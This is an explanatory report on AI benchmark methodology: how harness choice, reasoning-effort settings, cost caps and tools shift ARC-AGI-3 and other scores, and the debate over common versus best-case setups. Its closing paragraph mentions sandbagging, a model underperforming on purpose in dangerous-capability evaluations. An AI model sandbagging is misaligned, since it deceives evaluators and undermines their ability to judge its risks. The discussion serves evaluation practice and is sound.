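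Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the software around the model, called the harness. The tasks are simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares how many actions the model takes with how many people needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise a conversation when it gets too long.

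Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness in November 2026. ARC Prize's results table lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% without naming the harness, but that score must come from the provider adapter, because Faisal gives 81.2% as the best score on the standard harness.

| Model | Provider adapter | Standard harness |
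|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.0% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The three models are within 2.5 points of one another with the provider adapter, but up to 31 points apart on the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads. A table that mixed the two could show Astra 19 points ahead of Fable 5.2 or 27 points behind. ARC Prize's results table lists scores from both harnesses in one column. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at almost 100%, but GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness.

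The near-tie with the provider adapter is weak evidence of parity because scores with the adapter are already close to 100%. In ARC Prize's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, going from no reasoning effort to maximum effort raised the score from 35.2% to 62.7% on the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 98.6% with the adapter. ARC Prize also runs each configuration only once, so readers can't tell how much the scores vary by chance.

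Models that are equal at one level of reasoning effort may not be equal at another. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon were about a point apart on all 16 answers at their highest settings. At low effort, Neon's score barely changed and Sol's fell by at least 18 points. The same setting name can also mean quite different amounts of reasoning. Both models ran at "xhigh", but Neon used an average of 9,852 reasoning tokens (units of text) per answer, while Sol used 274. Developers count these tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 36-fold difference.

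Limits on tokens or money usually hide gaps on long tasks. If model A can solve 8% more tasks than model B, but only by working longer than the limit allows, the two will score the same. A limit can also lower one model's score more than another's. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran out of its output allowance on 2% of its answers in Humanity's First Exam, and this affected about 15% of the question families. ARC Prize has a policy of capping the cost of each run at $10,000, but it lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for GPT-6 Astra. A cap that applies to some models but not others would make their scores hard to compare.

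Tools can replace abilities that a benchmark is meant to measure. ARC Prize does not let models run code or search the web by default. When it tested GPT-6 Astra in a separate harness that allowed code, the model wrote its own game-solving programs, including one for finding routes through mazes. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

On January 30, 2026, CAISI, which is part of NIST, announced the initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on running evaluations, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It invited comments until March 31. The draft's recommendations cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". In its own evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's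 published score on one benchmark before relying on the rest, which is useful because it helps rule out a faulty setup.

### A common setup or each model at its best

Evaluators disagree about whether to run all models under one setup or each with the settings that suit it. OpenAI and ARC Prize argued about this in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two of OpenAI's own settings. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history when the conversation grew too long. OpenAI's settings kept the reasoning and summarised the history, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

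OpenAI argues that it trains its models with these settings and uses them in its products, so an evaluation without them tests a setup customers never use. A common setup can also accidentally favour one developer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked features available to Claude.

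ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair. If every developer supplies its own software, a higher score may come from better engineering around the model rather than the model itself. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface. Deciding what to write down is part of the skill ARC Prize wants to measure, and a model that takes good notes loses less when its private reasoning disappears. Since September 2026, ARC Prize has reported results from both harnesses.

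Testing two models in the same setup can show that they are equally capable in that setup, which is useful to researchers and to companies that plan to run several models through the same software. Running each model at its best can show that two products are equally capable when used as their developers intend, which is what most buyers want to know. A buyer with a fixed budget can combine the two approaches by letting each developer choose the settings while limiting every model to the same cost per task.

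The choice is clearer when the claim is that a new model is no more capable than an old one at something dangerous, such as hacking. The evaluator should run the new model at its best, with the tools a determined attacker would use, because any handicap makes the claim easier to support. A model may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging, and no margin can correct for that. Mowshowitz (2026) lists sandbagging among his concerns about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.
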